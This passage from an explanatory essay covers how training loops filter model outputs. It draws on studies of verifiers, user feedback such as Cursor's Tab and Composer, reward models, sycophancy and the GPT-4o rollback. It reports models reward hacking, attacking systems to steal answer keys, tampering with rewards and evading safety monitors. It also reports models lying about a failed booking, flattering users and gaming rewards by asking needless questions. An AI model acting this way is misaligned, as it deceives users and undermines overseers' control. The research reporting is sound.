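Between the first and second intermediate versions, checking answers with verifiers raised AIME accuracy by 15 points but did not improve how the model came across to users, and its ArenaHard score fell slightly. The small set of readable examples had the opposite effect, raising the ArenaHard score by 23 points and lowering AIME accuracy by 19.

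Some of the final jump to 92.3 may reflect a match between the helpfulness judge and the benchmark rather than greater user satisfaction. DeepSeek trained the judge on comparisons made by another of its models, which it had prompted in ArenaHard's format.

### When outputs pass without doing the job

A model can also pass a test without solving the general problem, for instance by recognising the test's inputs and returning the expected results. Researchers call this reward hacking. If a loop accepts such an exploit, it trains the model to repeat it, as it does with tricks that get past a proof checker.

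Hard tasks make this worse, for the same reason that mistranslated theorems are common among the solved ones. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts use an exploit that always works. Exploits then make up 2% of the accepted outputs on tasks where honest attempts succeed half the time, but two thirds on tasks where honest attempts succeed once in 200 tries. Adding harder problems to a loop therefore increases the share of exploits in its accepted data, unless the tests improve at the same pace.

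In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks in training also misbehaved in other situations. In a larger experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be exploitable. They consider the result a plausible picture of what normal training might produce if Anthropic did not work hard to prevent reward hacking.

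As expected, the model learned to exploit the environments. In simulated security exercises, it also attacked systems it had no permission to access in order to steal an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. The version from before this training never carried out unauthorised attacks in the same exercises.

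The model behaved well when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaving would not have raised its score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect rewards beyond the task. Its written reasoning during the attacks was about satisfying the grader or scoring highly. It seems to have learned to pursue acceptance itself, by any available means.

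This complicates the case for keeping people out of the filter. Kumar and Garrabrant worried that a system trained on human approval would learn what its reviewers miss. A sound verifier avoids that problem, but training with a flawed one may teach a model to look for what any grader will accept, including a human auditor. The experiment didn't test whether this habit carries over to human reviewers, though the model did give dangerous advice when a grader seemed to reward it.

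Ordinary behaviour checks were also poor at revealing the problem, because many of them contain no grader to satisfy. Qi and colleagues recommend searching training environments for exploits before training and monitoring what models do during it. They also suggest inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that exploits are allowed there, so that it is less likely to learn cheating as a general habit. None of these measures is a complete solution, and the researchers expect reward hacking to become harder to prevent as models improve.

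The people who write the tests can look for some of the flaws themselves. For each FrontierCode task, the author had to act as a lazy or hostile programmer and try to pass the tests with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. The author then had to write a valid solution quite unlike the original and see whether it failed. Both checks would suit any test suite about to be used as a filter, because the first can reveal exploits and the second can reveal tests that require guesses they should not.

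## When people decide, directly or through a learned judge

Tests and answer keys cover only the requirements someone has written down. For everything else, developers can let people decide which outputs to keep. The loop hardly changes, except that the developer has to choose which reactions count as acceptance. How informative these reactions are depends on who the people are and what they can see.

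| Who judges | What they see | What counts as acceptance | How it usually returns to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | A prompt and two or more answers | Choosing one answer over another | A reward model learns from the choices and scores new outputs |
| Users | A suggestion or an answer to their own request | Keeping it, or pressing thumbs-up | The logged reaction becomes a reward |
| Experts | A whole change or article in its context | Merging or publishing it | The accepted work becomes an example to imitate or a source of tests |

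Experts tend to know most about what an output is for, since they will have to maintain the code or put their name to the article. But they make few decisions and can be inconsistent, as METR's maintainers showed. Users make far more decisions, usually while busy with something else.

Users also judge answers to their own questions, which may give agreeable answers an advantage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that training on users' judgements produces more flattery than training on independent raters' judgements, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a user's messages can also reveal what will work on that user. A model normally has no information about the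 rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters in general.

### How Cursor trains on the Tab key

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model behind this feature on users' decisions.

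They give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model does best by making no suggestion when acceptance is less likely than that. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance of making further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Users show which suggestions they accept, but Cursor sets the threshold by deciding how many unwanted suggestions one good suggestion is worth.

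The training method needs user reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an old version are to suggestions the new one might not make. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day. It needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. Users' decisions therefore provided information mostly about when they want to be interrupted, and little about what good code looks like.

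Users' decisions can provide plenty of this information. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Even if only one in a hundred led to a suggestion, users would make four million decisions a day, which could convey up to four million bits.

The developer also has to define a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building a similar loop, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The training data can therefore record a rejection when the programmer only looked away to answer the phone.

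### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that developers can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but simulating the programmer is much harder. Training on real use avoids the need to simulate the programmer.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, runs a set of tests to make sure it hasn't got worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, edits by the trained version stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. Cursor published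 no margins of error for these figures.

Composer also learned two unwanted habits. One was sending invalid commands to tools, such as the program that reads files, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor initially discarded any example containing an invalid command, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by sending one. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

The other habit was asking questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking the user to clarify the request instead of attempting a risky edit. Clarifying questions are often useful, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking them, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. The developers noticed this through their monitoring and changed the reward.

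Neither habit reflects a preference of Cursor's users. Their reactions reached the model through rules the developers had written, and the model also learned to exploit gaps in those rules. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they have work to finish, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for exploits that annoy people. But monitoring revealed the excessive questions, and a user who receives a polite question has little reason to complain.

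### Useful, convenient or unchecked

Suppose a programmer starts writing a function to count divisors, the editor suggests the faulty program that gives 10 for 36, and the programmer presses Tab. The log records the same acceptance whether they read the code and thought it was correct, planned to rewrite half of it and only wanted to save some typing, or barely looked at it.

What people do after accepting an output can narrow down what their acceptance meant. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first trained its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket that users accept 95% of the time scores higher than a 300-character function that they accept 30% of the time, although the function saves an average of 90 characters of typing per suggestion and the bracket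 less than one. GitHub therefore began to count the characters that users accept and later keep. Its new model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

Counting retained characters shows when a programmer accepted code and then rewrote it, but not whether anyone checked the code. Mistakes that nobody notices stay in the file, so a loop that rewards retention rewards them too. Composer's users typically react within an hour of an edit, so a bug that appears a month later comes too late to affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, since users will be judging a finished result.

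Rejections are also hard to interpret, because a good suggestion rejected for interrupting someone's train of thought gets the same label as a bad one. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which developers rejected about 70% of Copilot's suggestions, and says that the difference between accepted and rejected suggestions is still not well understood.

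### Why the mistakes people miss build up

Even careful reviewers miss some kinds of mistakes more often than others. Suppose 80% of a model's outputs are sound, 10% have an obvious flaw and 10% have a subtle one. Reviewers accept 90% of the sound outputs, 5% of the obviously flawed ones and 80% of the subtly flawed ones. After each round, the developer trains the model until its outputs match the accepted ones.

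| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an obvious flaw | 10% | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| Outputs with a subtle flaw | 10% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Outputs that reviewers accept | 80.5% | 88.5% | 89.1% |
| Flawed outputs that reviewers accept | 42.5% | 76% | 80% |

The filter has halved the number of flawed outputs, but the reviewers now accept about three quarters of the flawed outputs they see, up from fewer than half. That share rose because the loop removed the mistakes the reviewers could catch, not because they became careless or the model learned to deceive them.

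If reviewers like a flaw, filtering makes it more common instead of merely failing to remove it. For example, if they accept 95% of flattering answers and 90% of accurate ones, the odds of a flattering answer over an accurate one rise by about 6% each round.

### The 2024 experiment on persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually involves training a reward model to predict human judgements, then training the main model on the reward model's scores.

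In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the other task, a model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They did this because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The filter for programs was therefore a verifier designed to miss the kinds of errors that people miss.

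The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Those judging answers could see the story, and those judging programs could run them on their own test cases.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
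|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs became more convincing but hardly more correct. After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied on tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

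Later work has weakened the part of this evidence that concerns question answering. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that about 87% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward models didn't see the stories at all, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded, and the model could not learn which answer was right.

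Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but this time they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while the original setup had produced no improvement. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

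They didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They still accept that training on human feedback can reward deception, but they object that the experiment gives little evidence of how often this happens in a properly built system. It does show what can happen when a judge lacks the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater who has no time to read the source is in much the same position as a reward model that never receives it.

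### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied feedback from users. Because risking harm to real people would have been unethical, they had language models play the users and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down reactions. They mainly used a reinforcement learning method designed for such reactions, but found similar results in early tests with a form of expert iteration.

In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and after a few rounds the assistant had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, the assistant played a therapist and learned to encourage users who wanted its support for harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs.

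The assistant learned to do this even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and it behaved normally with the other 98%. Feedback from the majority had little effect on how the assistant treated the 2%, because a filter shapes the model's answers to each prompt separately and these users' descriptions contained clues that set them apart.

The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about its success but began to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination, and the judge was less likely to remove these conversations. In the therapy setting, the judge could identify most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones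 that the judge let through.

The simulated users were cruder than real ones and the models were small, so the experiment shows that a loop can find and exploit a vulnerable minority, but not how often this happens in real products. A milder example occurred the following year in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

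OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The company trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards, and its early assessment was that this new reward and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may also have contributed.

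A small change in the reward weights can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the reward from users' reactions scores the flattering answer three points higher. With a weight of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on users' reactions, the honest answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 puts the flattering answer ahead by the same amount.

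Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the required ones measured sycophancy. In a trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users tend to prefer flattery, a more flattering model will gain approval both during training and in a later trial. Kumar and Garrabrant warned about this loss of independence, and here it did not require the model to understand anyone in particular. The testers were also people, but they had different standards and had not supplied the training signal.

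OpenAI now treats problems with a model's behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. A thumbs-down remains useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret because the answer may have been good or just pleasant to hear.

### When judges disagree

OpenAI pointed out in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. A loop that trains one model on everyone's choices has to combine their tastes, and the result may not be what most people prefer.

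Zhao and colleagues extended the mathematical model of repeated human choice to cover this situation. Each candidate output y has a shared score r(y) plus a random amount ε(y), which represents differences between people and changes of mood. With very many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of an output by

Q(y) = e^{r(y)} × (the average of e^{ε(y)})

and rescales. Without fresh outside data, the loop converges on the outputs with the highest Q. Since Q averages exponentials instead of scores, a few very high scores can outweigh many moderate ones.

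For example, suppose everyone gives proof A a score of 1, while 80% of people give proof B a 0 and 20% give it a 3. Proof A has the higher average score (1 versus 0.6), and 80% of people prefer it. But Q is about 2.7 for A and 4.8 for B, so the odds of B over A grow by a factor of almost 1.8 each round. Starting from an even split, B makes up about 95% of the proofs after five rounds.

This result assumes that the random amounts representing disagreement are independent from one candidate to the next, as if a different person had scored each proof. If instead one person with settled tastes makes each choice, those who prefer A mostly keep choosing A and the enthusiasts keep choosing B. With the same numbers, the loop then settles at about 81% A, close to the proportions in the population. A developer who wants to preserve minority tastes therefore needs to know whether each choice came from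 one person or from scores pooled across many people.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the scores can completely change the final result. If A's Q is slightly higher than B's, the loop ends with only A, but a tiny error in B's favour makes it end with only B. In practice, reaching either result could take a long time. With a score gap of 0.001, turning even odds into 10 to 1 takes about 2,300 rounds.

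Mixing in data from a fixed source, such as real examples or outputs from the original model, prevents this instability. Where people choose among K candidates, the proof requires the fixed source to supply more than (K − 1)/K of each round's training data, which is over half for two candidates and over three quarters for four. If it supplies 80% with four candidates, score errors of up to 0.05 can never shift more than five percentage points of the model's probability. The theory does not establish whether smaller shares would also work. Such a large share of fixed data also limits what the model can learn from people's choices.

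### What a reward model keeps

People are too slow to judge every output in a large training run, so developers often use a reward model. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns scores that reproduce their choices. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y to y′ is

1 / (1 + e^{−(r(y) − r(y′))}).

If 60% of raters prefer proof A to proof B, A's score should be ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher.

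Once training on the comparisons ends, developers usually keep the reward model fixed while it filters outputs. It then works like a verifier, although it learned its rule from people's choices, and using it repeatedly adds no new information about people. The scores in the example preserve the 60–40 split, but the way a loop uses them may not. If the developer keeps only the highest-scoring of several outputs, A always beats B, whereas people choosing between the two proofs would have put B into the training data 40% of the time.

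Other parts of the human signal are lost before filtering begins. A comparison doesn't record why a rater preferred one answer, so the reward model may learn to favour longer answers instead, as Li and colleagues' judge did. The reward model can also lack information that the raters had, such as the stories in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Biases that raters share carry over readily into a reward model trained on their choices. Shapira and colleagues study this in answers to users who hold a false belief. They compare each answer that agrees with the user to each one that corrects the user, and average the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), over these pairs, where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. If the average is positive and the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the model will score agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones.

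A few errors that raters strongly dislike can outweigh a mild preference for agreement. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, but prefer the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average log-odds of preferring agreement is about −0.28, so the reward model scores correction higher even though agreement won nine of the ten comparisons.

Selection then amplifies the bias. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer slightly above every correction. Picking the highest-scoring of eight answers gives an agreeing one with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. The size of the score gap doesn't matter because selection uses only the ranking. If the model never agreed with the false belief, there would be no agreeing answers to select.

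To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues instructed a model to write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each of a set of factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. The answers may not be typical, because the model was told whether to agree with the user or correct them.

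Researchers have proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement, but did not train a model this way. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is another learned judge with mistakes that a model could exploit.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each output. The rubric for GitHub's judge of code suggestions has three headings. Quality includes valid syntax and consistent style, relevance covers staying on the task, and helpfulness includes saving the programmer effort and avoiding outdated functions. GitHub also uses similar criteria to reward its model in reinforcement learning.

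The people who write such a judge's rubric state some of their purposes directly, and a short sentence can specify something that would take many comparisons to convey. People also influence the judge indirectly, because it interprets words like "helpful" using what it learned from human text and from training on human preferences. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or other models might avoid raters' biases. That seems more likely for a rule about outdated functions than for a vague request to reward helpful answers, where the judge may favor agreement, as raters do.

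Rubrics are at least easier to inspect and correct than reward models. Shapira and colleagues needed 128 answers per question to find a reward model's bias, whereas a person can read a rubric and notice what is missing. GitHub found a gap in its rubric when an early version of its model started padding code with comments, and it added a rule that penalises unnecessary comments.

A more detailed rubric doesn't always make a better judge. Williams and colleagues tried giving their judge a list of principles instead of a general instruction to identify harm, and neither version was clearly better across their settings. AlphaProof Nexus's raters similarly gave high marks to some proof sketches that had only moved the difficulty elsewhere.

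Developers can also use written criteria to change an output directly instead of accepting or rejecting it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model had made a mistake. The hint made a correct choice more likely, and Cursor trained the model to behave the same way without it. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication. A hint identifies the step that went wrong, which is almost impossible to infer from a single verdict on a task with hundreds of steps.

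### Updating the judge during the loop

A fixed judge becomes less reliable as the model changes. The judge was trained on raters' comparisons of outputs from an early version of the model, but training moves the model towards whatever scores highest, which may include kinds of output that no rater saw. The judge's scores for these outputs are extrapolations, and the loop favours outputs whose scores are too high.

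Developers can respond by asking people to evaluate the model's current outputs and retraining the learned judge on the results. This adds new information about people's judgments to the loop. It works well when the judge has made mistakes that people would catch, such as giving high scores to padded code.

New labels help less with mistakes that people miss. In the example with obvious and subtle flaws, reviewers wrongly approve 42.5% of the flawed outputs at the start and 76% after one round. A judge retrained then would learn from fewer flawed outputs, and a much larger share of them would be mislabeled. More labels from the same reviewers would make the judge more confident but would not correct its errors. Reviewers with more time, or with information the first group lacked, could provide the correct labels.

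A judge can also change without any new human decisions. Li and colleagues trained one on its own earlier verdicts, and it ended up rejecting nearly everything. Developers can instead change the rule by hand, as Cursor did when it began to count broken commands as failures. Such a change adds only a few bits of information, but developers choose it after seeing exactly what went wrong.

Chandna and colleagues note that each reward model has its own scale, so every update to the judge makes progress harder to measure. If the average score rises from 1.2 to 1.5 after an update, the outputs may have improved, or the new judge may give the same outputs higher scores. A developer can check by using both versions of the judge to score a set of outputs saved from before the update.

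## What the starting model and the choice of tasks bring in

Even a filter that judges correctness perfectly can let many other properties into the training data, both from the model that writes the outputs and from the choice of tasks.

### A liking for cats, passed on in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They use a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program throws out every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model, which never sees the prompt about cats, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it names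 cats more often than it did before training.

Cloud's group also found that student models picked up harmful behaviour from a misaligned teacher model's numbers, code or written reasoning, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026).

Cloud's group found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights, and offered a theoretical reason. A simplified version for squared error fits in a few lines. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's extra training has moved its weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One step of training the student to match the teacher moves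 the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The component of that step in the direction of d is proportional to

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. The argument doesn't apply if the two models start from different weights.

The pull can be very weak and still have an effect. In a small experiment with handwritten digits in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a student network trained only on a teacher's auxiliary outputs, which have nothing to do with naming digits, still learned to recognise 55% of digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. About 78% of the training steps pushed it towards recognising digits, but the average cosine between the direction of training and the direction that would improve digit recognition was only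 0.008, which is close to a right angle. This slight alignment was enough because it was repeated over so many steps.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much it matters that teacher and student share a starting model. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control did, and the median rise in its probability among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. A shared starting model is not necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger in this setting. In a different setting, where the student wrote the text and the teacher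 supplied probabilities for each next token, models with a shared start had no consistent advantage.

Tang and colleagues also found that how often a teacher uses each number can be enough to pass on some of its preference. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies. The random lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so something about the sequences must also matter in OLMo. No check on individual replies could catch a signal like this, because every number is acceptable and only the proportions are unusual.

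The effect is fragile in some settings. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the add-on in LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, against 9% before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer when training all the weights. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer that way, with a plain optimiser and a high learning rate, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

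In a self-improvement loop, the teacher and student share a starting model by design. If training continues from the current model, any trait it has is already in the weights, and the filter only fails to remove it. If the developers restart each round from the original model, as Singh and colleagues did, the previous round's model is the teacher and the original model is the student. Restarting may therefore not remove a trait that the previous model had picked up.

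### Filtered actions and honest solutions

Lists of numbers are very unlike the data in a real loop. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, used agents that manage files and accounts. They trained a teacher to delete things, then had it write 400 plans for 60 prompts requesting harmless jobs, such as listing files. A filter discarded every plan that mentioned deletion in any of 25 forms or named a destructive tool. They trained students on the remaining plans, then tested them on ambiguous cases, such as a suspicious file that they could either archive or delete.

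The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Part of this increase came from the teacher's terse style, which apparently led students to act at once. A control group whose teacher had the same style but chose reversible actions was destructive 6.9% of the time. In a more realistic test, where agents could investigate before acting, 33.9% of the biased students' episodes ended in destruction, compared with 11.2% for the control group and 6.4% for the untrained model. Results on the first test ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs.

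Part of the signal may have come from the filter itself. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but hardly any of the controls', and in one run only 22 of the 60 prompts survived. The jobs missing from the data therefore depended on where the teacher tended to delete things. Someone reading the surviving plans one at a time would find nothing wrong with them. Dang and colleagues couldn't confirm this explanation, and it can't account for everything, because larger models showed the effect even when the filter kept most of the data.

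*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini wrote programs for problems with one wrong test case. The prompt urged it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the wrong one. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and trained the model on them without the prompt. The model then cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind.

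The programs contained no cheating, but half of the accompanying reasoning mentioned the tests, and a third stated an intention to pass them. Training reinforced that way of thinking along with the correct code. The same data also produced more cheating in other OpenAI models than data from ordinary training did, which suggests that the effect was not purely subliminal. The training reduced cheating in two models that already cheated often, so the outcome depends on the model's initial habits. In a self-improvement loop, a test suite checks only the program, but the model usually trains on the reasoning too.

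Researchers gave teacher models traits such as a liking for cats or a habit of deleting files, and the students learned something about their teachers. These traits are not information about what people want, but the experiments do establish that checking every output doesn't determine what the whole set will teach. If a starting model has a detailed picture of what people like or overlook, correct outputs might help to preserve that picture or pass it on. The experiments didn't test this with proofs, and a narrow set of tasks might well weaken the effect. Askin and colleagues found that, for a given teacher, changing the training prompts changed how much harmful behaviour the student inherited, while the teacher determined the kinds of task in which it appeared.

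Good traits can also be passed on this way. Askin and colleagues could repair a misbehaving model by training it on well-behaved outputs from almost any single subject and type of task, or by giving it a well-behaved teacher. The limit on what a loop can learn about people still holds, because everything passed on was already in the model that wrote the outputs.

### Better results from random rewards

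If traits of the starting model can survive a filter, abilities can too, which makes it hard to tell how much of an improvement the filter caused. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with increasingly useless rewards. They then measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
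|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip gives the model no information about mathematics, yet it produced nearly three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The probability of a reward affected the speed of training but had little effect on the final result, unless it was zero. In that case training did not change the model, because GRPO had no differences between rewards to work with.

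Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, by contrast, mostly showed little change or got worse with useless rewards. Qwen's gains from these rewards were also smaller on newer problems. On the 2025 AIME competition, whose questions postdate the models' training data, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better, and the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often reasons by writing Python code, even though it can't run it. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the useless rewards, it wrote code in about 90% of solutions or more. This shift can't explain the whole gain in accuracy. The figures from before training imply an overall accuracy of 49.4%. If the model had switched to code in every solution and otherwise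 stayed the same, it would have reached 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The coin-flip reward produced a gain of 21.4 points, so some types of solution must also have become more accurate.

In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards can favour some outputs over others. GRPO limits how far training can push a token's probability in one update, often to within 20% of its old value. Once a token has risen past the upper limit, rewards no longer push it up, but penalties still push it down. Once it has fallen past the lower limit, penalties no longer push it down, but rewards still push it up. A token with a probability of 0.5 therefore tends to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so only the lower limit affects it. On average, random rewards make such likely tokens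 even likelier, which strengthens the starting model's existing tendencies.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any. Wu and colleagues also found that the untrained Qwen model did far better without the official chat format, so much of its apparent improvement only made up for the effect of that format.

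They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave marginal gains at best, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model. They concluded that useless rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

Contamination probably doesn't fully explain the gains either. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that useless rewards can help even without contamination, and that making a model more confident is not enough to make it more accurate. Mao and colleagues also got large gains on arithmetic with a model other than Qwen, OLMo 2. They attribute these gains to random updates sometimes reinforcing useful behaviour the starting model could already produce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes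 the question as open because the competing studies used different prompts, models and limits on updates.

Whichever side of the dispute is right, a developer can estimate a filter's contribution by taking the gain from training with its real verdicts and subtracting the gain from the same training with random ones. For Qwen on MATH-500, that is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points. Rewarding agreement with the answer key gained only 2 points more than rewarding agreement with the model's own most common answers. On Wu and colleagues' fresh arithmetic problems, nearly all of the improvement depended on correct rewards. The subtraction is only approximate, because both runs may be approaching the same ceiling, but without it a developer might credit a verifier with abilities the starting model already had. The same caution applies to human qualities such as readability. If a model's proofs become easier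 to read while it trains with Lean, the updates may just have strengthened a habit from pretraining.

### Who chooses the problems

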